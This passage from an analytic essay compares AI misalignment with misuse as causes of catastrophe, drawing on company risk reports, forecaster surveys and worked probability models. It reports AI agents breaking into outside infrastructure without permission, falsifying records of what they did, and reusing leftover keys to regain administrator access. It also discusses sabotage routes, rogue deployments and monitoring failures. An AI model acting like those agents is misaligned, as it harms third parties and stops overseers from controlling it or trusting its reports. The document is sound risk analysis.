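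OpenAI's strongest evidence that its products are safer than these tests is an experiment it ran afterwards. Giving models the instructions and software that ordinary customers get could reduce their tendency to attack outside infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tried it on. These preliminary results suggest that the breach reflects the risks of testing without safeguards more than those of everyday use.

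Even a hundredfold reduction has to be set against the amount of use. Suppose that 3% of agents misbehave seriously when given a hopeless task under test conditions, and that ordinary safeguards cut this to 0.03%. A million equally hopeless tasks would then produce

1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300

seriously misbehaving agents. The numbers are invented, and most customers' tasks have nothing to do with hacking. But customers do set impossible tasks without realising it, and they set far more tasks in total than a company's testers do.

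It is more worrying that OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the commands they had begun running on Hugging Face's machines. A company can recover from nine days of data theft by replacing credentials and rebuilding servers, but nine days of interference with a water supply would be long enough for an outbreak of disease.

The absence of deaths so far is only weak evidence of safety. Even if each of 100 notified organisations counted as a separate trial, seeing no deaths would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% per incident. Counting them separately is generous, because many of the incidents probably had the same cause. More importantly, OpenAI had not put these agents in charge of anything dangerous. The incidents are good evidence that current agents can be able and willing to break into real systems without permission, but much weaker evidence about what would happen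 if people gave similar agents control of a chemical plant.

### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would take misaligned actions on their own that contributed substantially to later catastrophes. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Other Anthropic staff and METR each reviewed the report and endorsed that risk level with some reservations.

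The full pilot report, Anthropic (2025), found that the evidence was strongly reassuring about harm that requires a model to work reliably for a long time without being caught, but less reassuring about harm from one-off actions. This difference matters a great deal for catastrophes short of takeover, because they could result from a single action, such as opening the wrong valve, whereas a takeover would almost certainly need sustained, hidden effort.

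In early 2026, Anthropic gave the same "very low" rating to Claude Opus 4.6. In an August report, it raised its broader estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That report also covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release and that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The assessment describes the situation on 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now feels long.

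The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind the new rating. Anthropic first sets aside misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered, and harm by routes it has not listed, and argues that both risks are low. It divides what remains into three kinds of misalignment and estimates each one roughly as follows:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that nobody stops it

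| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low | Low, because models lack the ability | Low |

For known misalignment, Anthropic's case relies on the second and third columns. It accepts that its models misbehave, but thinks they are mostly trying too hard to do the task they were given. For unknown kinds, the case depends heavily on the claim that models probably can't act against the company in secret. The lack of signs of severe misalignment is reassuring only if this claim is true, because severe misalignment would then probably have left signs. Otherwise, Anthropic would see no signs whether or not its models were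 severely misaligned.

The Hugging Face breach is evidence both for and against this claim. The agents were remarkably frank in their private reasoning, as Anthropic would hope, but within a few days some of them learned to falsify the record of what they had done, without being taught how. After the breach, Anthropic became less confident that severe, widespread misalignment would not arise by accident. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's behaviour in the AI Security Institute's incident.

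Anthropic argues that it would stop harmful behaviour in time because a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where the company is monitoring, the company would notice at least one, and it would act on it. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 66%.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the last step deserves more doubt than it usually gets, because noticing misbehaviour is of little use if the people who notice it take it for an ordinary nuisance. Its agents made many attempts, some in monitored places, and staff noticed in May, June and early July. The people who saw the June alert decided the test could continue, and the repairs in July did not prevent a new attack. Anthropic may respond to alerts better than OpenAI did, and it has now seen what can happen if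 it doesn't.

The rating is also low partly because the models' abilities are limited. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the routes it lists, and that current models are not capable enough. A rating based on limited ability should get worse with each more capable model unless something else improves, whereas one based on good training and monitoring could hold.

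### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report concerns "rogue deployments", in which agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or control. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR analysed 44 incidents of misalignment. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust.

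The events at OpenAI fit that conclusion fairly well. The agents on the message board were running because OpenAI had started them, so they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense. But they pursued their own project for days without the company understanding what they were doing, and most of the activity stopped when their runs ended. It is less comforting that some of their means of access remained after that. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found security keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal service.

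### Which harms the reviews cover

Anthropic's August report defines its subject as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of significantly harmful future outcomes. The definition does not mention takeover, so a later catastrophe that left humans in control could in principle count. But the harm is indirect, because the model does something now, such as altering the results of safety research, that makes a disaster more likely later.

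The eight routes to harm that Anthropic examines make the emphasis clearer:

- holding back effort on safety research, or actively sabotaging it;
- planting hidden flaws in code, or corrupting training data, to help or influence future models;
- escaping to outside computers, or running undetected inside the company;
- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

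Most of these would matter mainly because they could help AI systems escape human control later. The last is an exception, because a model that distorted a government's decisions could contribute to a war. Escape to outside computers could also lead to an attack on infrastructure. None of the eight describes an agent that kills people directly while doing its ordinary job.

The hypothetical agent that protects its score by keeping districts without power has no wish to influence future models, and it doesn't need to escape or interfere with anyone's research. In Anthropic's scheme, it would probably fall among the routes that the company has not listed. Anthropic rates the risk from those routes as low because it has thought carefully about what could go wrong and believes its list is sufficient. The LessWrong post calls that argument unsatisfying, and it is especially weak here because the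 missing route is fairly obvious.

The reviews also focus on the wrong places for this kind of harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers agents working inside AI companies, which makes sense for someone worried about loss of control, because those agents can affect the next generation of models and often run with fewer safeguards. Anthropic likewise argues that outside use carries less risk, partly because customers tend to use models more conservatively. But AI companies do not run power grids or hospitals, so the agents with the most direct means of killing people will mostly be working for customers.

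A "low" rating therefore cannot be applied to catastrophes short of takeover, because it gives no probability and mainly concerns a different question. Anthropic's argument from limited capability applies only in part. Limited capability protects well against a model that would have to sabotage research for months without being caught. It gives some protection against a model that would have to break into a power company, although the attack on Hugging Face suggests that this protection is weakening. It gives almost no protection against a model that already has the controls.

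## What reviewers and forecasters estimate

The answers of people who assessed Carlsmith's argument premise by premise imply a probability for a catastrophe short of takeover, which the companies' risk reviews do not give. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, requested reviews of a draft of his report, and his page *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects those whose writers agreed to publication. The reviewers included Kokotajlo, Thorstad and Nanda, the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecaster Eli Lifland, an anonymous software engineer, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI.

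The forecasting company Good Judgment then put almost the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. Their final median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises, which concern building advanced AI and the difficulty of making it safe, and much less confident in the last three.

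The first four credences give the chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, and the fifth splits it:

P(at least a trillion-dollar failure) = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 ≈ 10.4%

P(failure with disempowerment) = 10.4% × 0.05 ≈ 0.5%

P(failure without disempowerment) = 10.4% × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

The table applies the same calculation to the reviewers. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

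| Whose credences | At least a trillion-dollar failure | Failure with disempowerment | Failure without disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 46.8% | 44.4% | 2.3% |
| Lifland | 39.5% | 31.6% | 7.9% |
| Levinstein | 25.4% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Nanda | 14.3% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| Carlsmith | 13.5% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 10.4% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| Tarsney | 8.8% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
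| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Garfinkel | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Thorstad | Under 0.01% | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.01% |

Nobody in the table stated these products, which can differ from the totals people did state for existential catastrophe. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but his stated total was 65%, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median total was 1%. If premise 5 accounted for that whole difference, their credence in it would be about 24% instead of 5%, and the implied chance of a failure without disempowerment would fall only from 9.9% to 7.9%.

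### Far apart on takeover, close on catastrophe

Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of takeover is about ten times the superforecasters', but their estimates for catastrophe short of takeover are close, at 8.1% for Carlsmith and 9.9% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' 1% total mostly reflects doubt about the last steps of Carlsmith's argument. Their medians imply about a one in ten chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, with humans nearly always remaining in charge afterwards.

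That closeness depends partly on multiplying medians, which can give a figure that few individuals would accept. Multiplying the superforecasters' first-round medians gives a 7.4% chance of a failure without disempowerment, but calculating it separately for each of the 20 people who answered every relevant question gives a median of only 2.5%. The average is 7.5%, though much of that comes from one forecaster at 65%. So a typical superforecaster was probably less worried than the 9.9% suggests. The contrast with takeover remains, since the median individual figure for disempowerment was about 0.2%, and 19 of the 21 put premise 5 below 50%.

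Kokotajlo, by contrast, gave a 95% probability to premise 5, which leaves only 2.3% for failures that stop short of permanent disempowerment. This fits his view that few systems would be dangerous enough to do such damage but too weak to win. He also doubted that people would get suitable warnings or respond to them well. Aschenbrenner gave premise 5 only 20%. He thought correction would be fairly easy because people would have better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. He made exceptions for very sudden improvements in AI and for long, coordinated deception by many systems.

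The anonymous engineer gave only a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure if the first three premises held (premise 4), because he or she expected early warnings to prevent most such failures. But the engineer gave a 90% chance that such a failure would lead to disempowerment (premise 5). These estimates are consistent if the failures that get past early correction are the ones that people cannot correct at all.

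Apart from Thorstad's, the estimates of failure without disempowerment range from 0.4% to 12.7%, which is narrower than the 0.5% to 44.4% range for failure with disempowerment. Some of this agreement is only arithmetic, because pessimists who expect nearly every failure to end in takeover and optimists who expect few failures of any kind must both give low estimates of failure without takeover. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel therefore differ by only one percentage point on catastrophe short of takeover, although they disagree about almost everything that leads to it.

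### Answers that assumed slower AI

Several reviewers gave low totals largely because they expected advanced AI to take longer. Wallace gave premise 1 a 10% chance by 2070 and Aschenbrenner gave it 25%. Setting everyone's first two premises to 100%, as earlier with Carlsmith's, changes the results a great deal:

| Whose other credences | At least a trillion-dollar failure | Failure with disempowerment | Failure without disempowerment |
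|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 67.5% | 64.1% | 3.4% |
| Wallace | 28.5% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Carlsmith | 26.0% | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| Aschenbrenner | 26.0% | 5.2% | 20.8% |
| Superforecasters | 14.5% | 0.7% | 13.8% |

Aschenbrenner's estimate now matches Carlsmith's in the first column because they gave the same credences to premises 3 and 4. Wallace is one of the least worried reviewers overall, but is slightly more worried than Carlsmith about a trillion-dollar failure.

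These people might not accept the new figures. Wallace suspected that learning to build such systems would be closely tied to understanding their goals, so their arrival might make him more optimistic about alignment. Others might become more pessimistic, because a faster arrival leaves less time to solve alignment.

### Forecasts of mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting project that Karger described to 80,000 Hours, from June to October 2022. The participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks, estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years and the chance that it would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. Hadshar and the institute give the median estimates.

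| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, over 10% of humanity dies | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, over 10% of humanity dies | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median probabilities of the two outcomes by 2100 differ by about 1.75 percentage points for the superforecasters and nine for the experts. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but it suggests that both groups expected at least three-quarters of AI catastrophes on this scale to leave survivors.

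The gap is closer to an upper limit on catastrophe short of takeover than to an estimate of it, because it would include an AI system that killed a billion people and ruled the rest. The questions also covered AI-caused deaths of every kind, including those from misuse. One team worried that overconfident armed forces would use AI in strategic planning and end up in a nuclear war. Another imagined a government cyberweapon that passed its tests and then started a real attack to prove itself, which would be misuse that turned into misalignment.

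The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, but the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.074%. On those medians, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. So even this sceptical group thought that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, it would be unusually likely to kill nearly everyone else.

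Because the accuracy of forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked, the tournament's organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The 20% of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.82%, close to the figure for all superforecasters, and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the group's figure. Like the group as a whole, they thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. It is unclear whether skill at predicting other forecasters' answers carries over to predicting what AI will do, especially since superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

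### Newer forecasts and misuse

LEAP asked similar questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The 10% figure is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but the two panels had different members and the 2022 question did not specify how fast AI would improve.

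LEAP did not separate misalignment from misuse either, but its forecasters explained what they expected to cause the smaller event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage). They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. This ranking gives some reason to take the hypothetical grid agent seriously, but it cannot be turned into a probability of misalignment, because an infrastructure error could be an ordinary accident and most cyberattacks have a human attacker.

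The study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to separating misuse of AI from misalignment. In late 2025, its experts rated 24 risks for the period to 2030, including the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. Even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and between 5% and 10% for AI pursuing conflicting goals.

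Neither range is an estimate of mass death. MIT FutureTech, which published the study's severity scale, says that experts had to use the highest level any type of harm could reach, so a worldwide loss of privacy was enough for the top level. The categories also overlap. The highest figure, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe if nobody takes extra precautions, was for "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes weapons development and deception in this category, and the experts could count harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents.

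These percentages look high beside LEAP's. LEAP's median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050, and a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it happened at all. Together these imply roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

by 2031, for AI-driven harm of every kind. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher figure to a single category by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50, though the same $100 billion. Their definition does include intangible harms that LEAP's leaves out, such as the collapse of democracy. Another possible reason is that people who rate 24 risks one at a time tend to give each of them a noticeable probability. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, at least one would occur with a probability of 85%. Saeri and colleagues themselves describe the numbers as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.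 The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

### Small panels and loose questions

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Samotsvety, a group of 13 successful forecasters, put the chance of a misaligned AI *takeover* by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% to AI killing a tenth of humanity by any means. Discussion does not seem to close such gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of argument in the tournament left both sides' estimates roughly unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, whose median estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12% respectively.

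Carlsmith's premises can also be read in different ways. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the advanced systems he describes would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. Those answers are compatible, because his systems need to outperform the best humans only at some important tasks, but someone who pictured a weaker system would naturally give a lower chance of disaster. One superforecaster's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.4%, but the same person gave an overall probability of 15%. Another gave an overall probability of "20% or around 0%".

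Even the second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist who thought disempowerment extremely unlikely, objected that Carlsmith had left out the connection between misuse and misalignment. A disaster caused by human misuse might prompt people to fix misaligned systems. If so, the probability of a misaligned catastrophe depends partly on whether a malicious person causes a disaster first, and none of the panels asked about that.

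Public estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, are looser still. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the figure at 10% to 20%, called such numbers "a wild guess". These estimates don't help gauge the risk of catastrophes short of takeover, because they combine different outcomes in one percentage.

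### The record on AI progress

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's early predictions. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve, and experts had given 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

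The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern more recently in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

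Other forecasts were more accurate. The research organisation Epoch AI found that median predictions for several 2025 tests were close, including a nearly exact one for very hard mathematics. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. The error matters because hacking is the skill an AI system would most need to attack infrastructure from outside.

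The errors were mostly about what AI can do, which bears directly on Carlsmith's first premise. Premises 4 and 5 also depend on what goals AI systems have and how people respond, so it would be too simple to raise every estimate of catastrophe by the same factor. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, so they have been better at predicting its effects on society than its scores on tests. That record is relevant to catastrophe, which is also an effect on society, but a rare disaster is much harder to predict than slow economic change.

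The track record does not show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust, either. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across the 38 tournament questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

The forecasters' conditional answers are a better guide to how much the speed of AI progress should matter. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded raised their median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. LEAP's experts considered a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. In their explanations, LEAP's forecasters agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt,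 but they disagreed about how large a disaster could become. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any could kill a tenth of humanity.

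## How misalignment compares with misuse at the same level of harm

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe combine misalignment with misuse, so they cannot be used to judge which is more likely. A fair comparison uses the same threshold of harm for both, but it is easy to apply different thresholds by accident. For example, someone might argue that misalignment is the greater danger because it could end in takeover, and then strengthen the case by adding that a misaligned system could also kill a million people without taking over. To be consistent, they would also have to count misuse that kills a million people.

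Lowering the threshold of harm raises the probability of both a misalignment catastrophe and a misuse catastrophe, and it can change which is more likely. Suppose misalignment has a 4% chance of causing a permanent loss of human control and misuse has a 1% chance. Lowering the threshold to a million deaths might raise these to 10% and 6%, so that misalignment is still more likely, or to 6% and 15%, so that misuse becomes more likely.

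The direction depends on how often each kind of catastrophe ends in permanent loss. If every permanent loss also crosses the lower threshold, then

L = P × (u / m)

P is the probability that misalignment causes a permanent loss divided by the probability that misuse does, and L is the same ratio at the lower threshold. The share of misuse catastrophes that end in permanent loss is u, and the share for misalignment catastrophes is m. The table takes m from three views of premise 5 in Carlsmith's argument and uses invented values of 10 for P and 5% for u.

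| Share of misalignment catastrophes that end in permanent loss | Misalignment ÷ misuse at the lower threshold |
|---|---|
| 95% (Soares) | 0.5, so misuse leads |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 1.25 |
| 5% (superforecasters' median) | 10 |

People who most fear takeover should therefore expect the biggest shift towards misuse when the threshold falls, because they think misalignment would cause few lesser catastrophes. The superforecasters would probably reject the starting ratio of 10, but anyone who shares their 5% has no reason to change the ranking. The 5% for misuse may be too high, since the superforecasters expected very few nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction. A lower figure would shift the comparison further towards misuse.

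### A model of both risks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI misuse adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, but does not model misalignment. It multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm a successful attack does. AI systems available at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

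A simpler model can cover both risks:

misuse catastrophes per year = attackers × access to AI × success rate without AI × AI's multiplier

misalignment catastrophes per year = agents × dangerous access × rate of harmful behaviour × failure to stop it

All the numbers below are illustrative, for a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

| Misuse | Value | Misalignment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or groups who make a serious attempt each year | 100 | AI agents at work | 10 million |
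| Share with a capable model and no working safeguards | 50% | Share that control something able to kill 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | 1 in 10,000 | Chance per year that such an agent behaves in a way that would kill them | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of times AI multiplies that chance | 4 | Chance that nobody stops it in time | 1 in 100 |
| **Expected catastrophes per year** | **0.02** | **Expected catastrophes per year** | **0.01** |

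With these inputs, the risk from misuse is twice the risk from misalignment. Each risk is the product of its inputs, so doubling any misalignment input or halving any misuse input would make the two equal. The useful question is which inputs could change by much more than a factor of two.

The share of agents with dangerous access is the estimate most likely to reverse the ranking, because companies and governments can raise it by deciding to. If it were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the figure for misalignment would be five times the figure for misuse. But AI's help to attackers could grow just as fast, and with a multiplier of 40, misuse would again be higher, at 0.2 compared with 0.1 for misalignment. The chance that nobody intervenes is also very uncertain, and could be far above 1% for a system that does its damage in seconds.

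The formulas count every catastrophe in which AI plays a part, including some that would have happened anyway. With a multiplier of 4, a quarter of the successful attackers would have succeeded without AI, and with the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for typical laboratory tasks, about 70% would have. The misalignment estimate needs a similar correction because human operators also cause blackouts, and an agent that replaced them might cause fewer. Correcting only one estimate would bias the comparison, as would using a different harm threshold for each.

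### Why misuse might rank first

Misuse needs no new motive, because some people already want to kill on a large scale. They usually lack the ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people with the ability may even tend to lack the motive, since someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei fears that AI will give a disturbed loner the skills of an expert virologist.

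AI could increase the risk of misuse by giving more people the ability to cause mass death. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one person in a million wants to cause mass death, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. If one person in 100,000 has the ability, and ability is unrelated to intent, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If AI gives the ability to one person in 1,000, the expected number rises to eight.

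That calculation assumes AI can supply the missing ability, but it did not clearly do so for the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Amodei's argument is therefore more convincing today for cyberattacks, where a model can do much of the work itself, than for biological weapons. It will become more convincing for biology if models get better at guiding people through practical work.

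An attacker intends to cause harm. A terrorist who wanted to black out a city could wait for a heatwave, choose the equipment that takes longest to replace, and try again after a failure. Misaligned agents more often cause harm while pursuing another goal, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get help with a test. They are therefore less likely to hit the target that would kill the most people.

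Safeguards on the leading models can stop only some attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that governments no longer think they can limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

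*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues for ranking biological misuse first among catastrophic risks because it requires no autonomous AI, only a model that makes pathogens easier to design and produce. Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues also ranked weapons and cyberattacks above AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, though with loose definitions of catastrophe.

### Why misalignment might rank first

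Misalignment doesn't require a malicious person, so any misaligned agent with enough access could cause a disaster. Police can help prevent misuse by watching extremist groups, and suppliers can refuse suspicious customers, but an agent running a water supply already has legitimate access to it.

People disagree about how quickly such access will grow. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be slow to trust AI with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important task.

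Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks the most aggressive users will set the pace of AI adoption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures show that AI advice can bypass an institution's normal checks. They are weaker evidence about AI control of equipment, because a patient cannot ignore a faulty medicine dispenser the way a doctor can ignore a chatbot.

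The paperclip test works best for faults that appear early and often. An agent might run a power grid well for two years, gain more authority because of that record, and then fail in its first severe heatwave.

Misaligned systems can also fail together. Amodei warns that companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that most AI systems could come from a very small number of base models. Suppose 1,000 agents control something dangerous, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour in a year. If their faults are unrelated, about one agent fails each year, and operators stop it 99% of the time. If they all share one fault, nothing happens in most years, but about once in 1,000 years every agent fails at once. If the operators are then so overwhelmed that they stop only half of the failures, and each of the other 500 kills 1,000 people, 500,000 people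 die.

| Chance per year | Misuse | Misalignment, unrelated faults | Misalignment, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least 100,000 deaths | 0.2% | Almost zero | 0.1% |

The misuse figure for 100,000 deaths assumes that one in ten successful attacks is that deadly. A shared fault makes misalignment less likely to cause a disaster of 1,000 deaths in a given year but much more likely to cause one of 100,000, so it raises misalignment's risk relative to misuse mainly at high death tolls. Real systems would fall between agents failing independently and all failing together, since agents with the same fault would rarely all encounter the conditions that trigger it on the same day.

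### Whether misalignment is too speculative to rank

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because the true risk might be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and better measurements could show which. They think nuclear war is different, because its probability reflects how events might unfold.

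AI Futures Project doubts that the line is so clear. Forecasts of nuclear war also depend on unknown facts and personal judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also points out that in early 2020, some people thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions.

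Whether a probability is known or uncertain does little to settle whether misalignment or misuse ranks higher. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the overall probability is 5%, the same as for a risk known to be 5%. The uncertainty does make research more valuable, because research might show which figure is right. A true risk of zero is also much less plausible for catastrophes short of takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is an AI that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips, and someone who doubts that scenario can still expect an agent to skip a safety check in a hospital.

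### Disasters that are both

Some disasters need both a malicious person and a misaligned system. Steinhardt argues in *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* (2023) that this combination creates some of the largest AI risks. Training a system to carry out cyberattacks pushes it towards aggressive behaviour, and it could then spread beyond its target, as a hacking system does in one of his scenarios.

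Attackers are also likely to take fewer precautions than ordinary developers. Steinhardt thinks careful developers can probably solve misalignment if they work hard enough, so more of the remaining risk would come from careless ones. He compares GPT-4 with Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that behaved far worse and threatened users, as evidence that poor development practices matter.

Whether misuse or misalignment ranks as the greater risk can depend on how disasters that need both are counted. Suppose misuse alone has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, misalignment alone has 2%, and disasters that need both have 4%. Misuse leads by 7% to 2% if these mixed cases count as misuse, but misalignment leads by 6% to 3% if they count as misalignment. For deciding what to prevent, it makes most sense to count them under both, because removing either cause would stop them. Misuse then scores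 7% and misalignment 6%. These two figures can't be added to get the total risk, which is 9%, because both include the mixed cases.

A case involving an AI system with a terrible goal can be misuse alone. In 2023 an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT, a bot instructed to destroy humanity, which got little further than posting threats online. This was misuse because the bot was pursuing the goal its user had given it, although *AI Is Not Normal Technology* offers it as an example of people telling AI to be misaligned.

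Misalignment can also lead to misuse. In the AI Futures Project story, Agent-4 leaks its own weights, and organised criminals can then run it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds a third cause, pressures in the wider system, which can amplify an individual failure. For example, a company that fears losing customers to a rival might release a model before it finishes testing. That model could be misaligned, easy for criminals to misuse, or both.

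### Alignment methods that also help attackers

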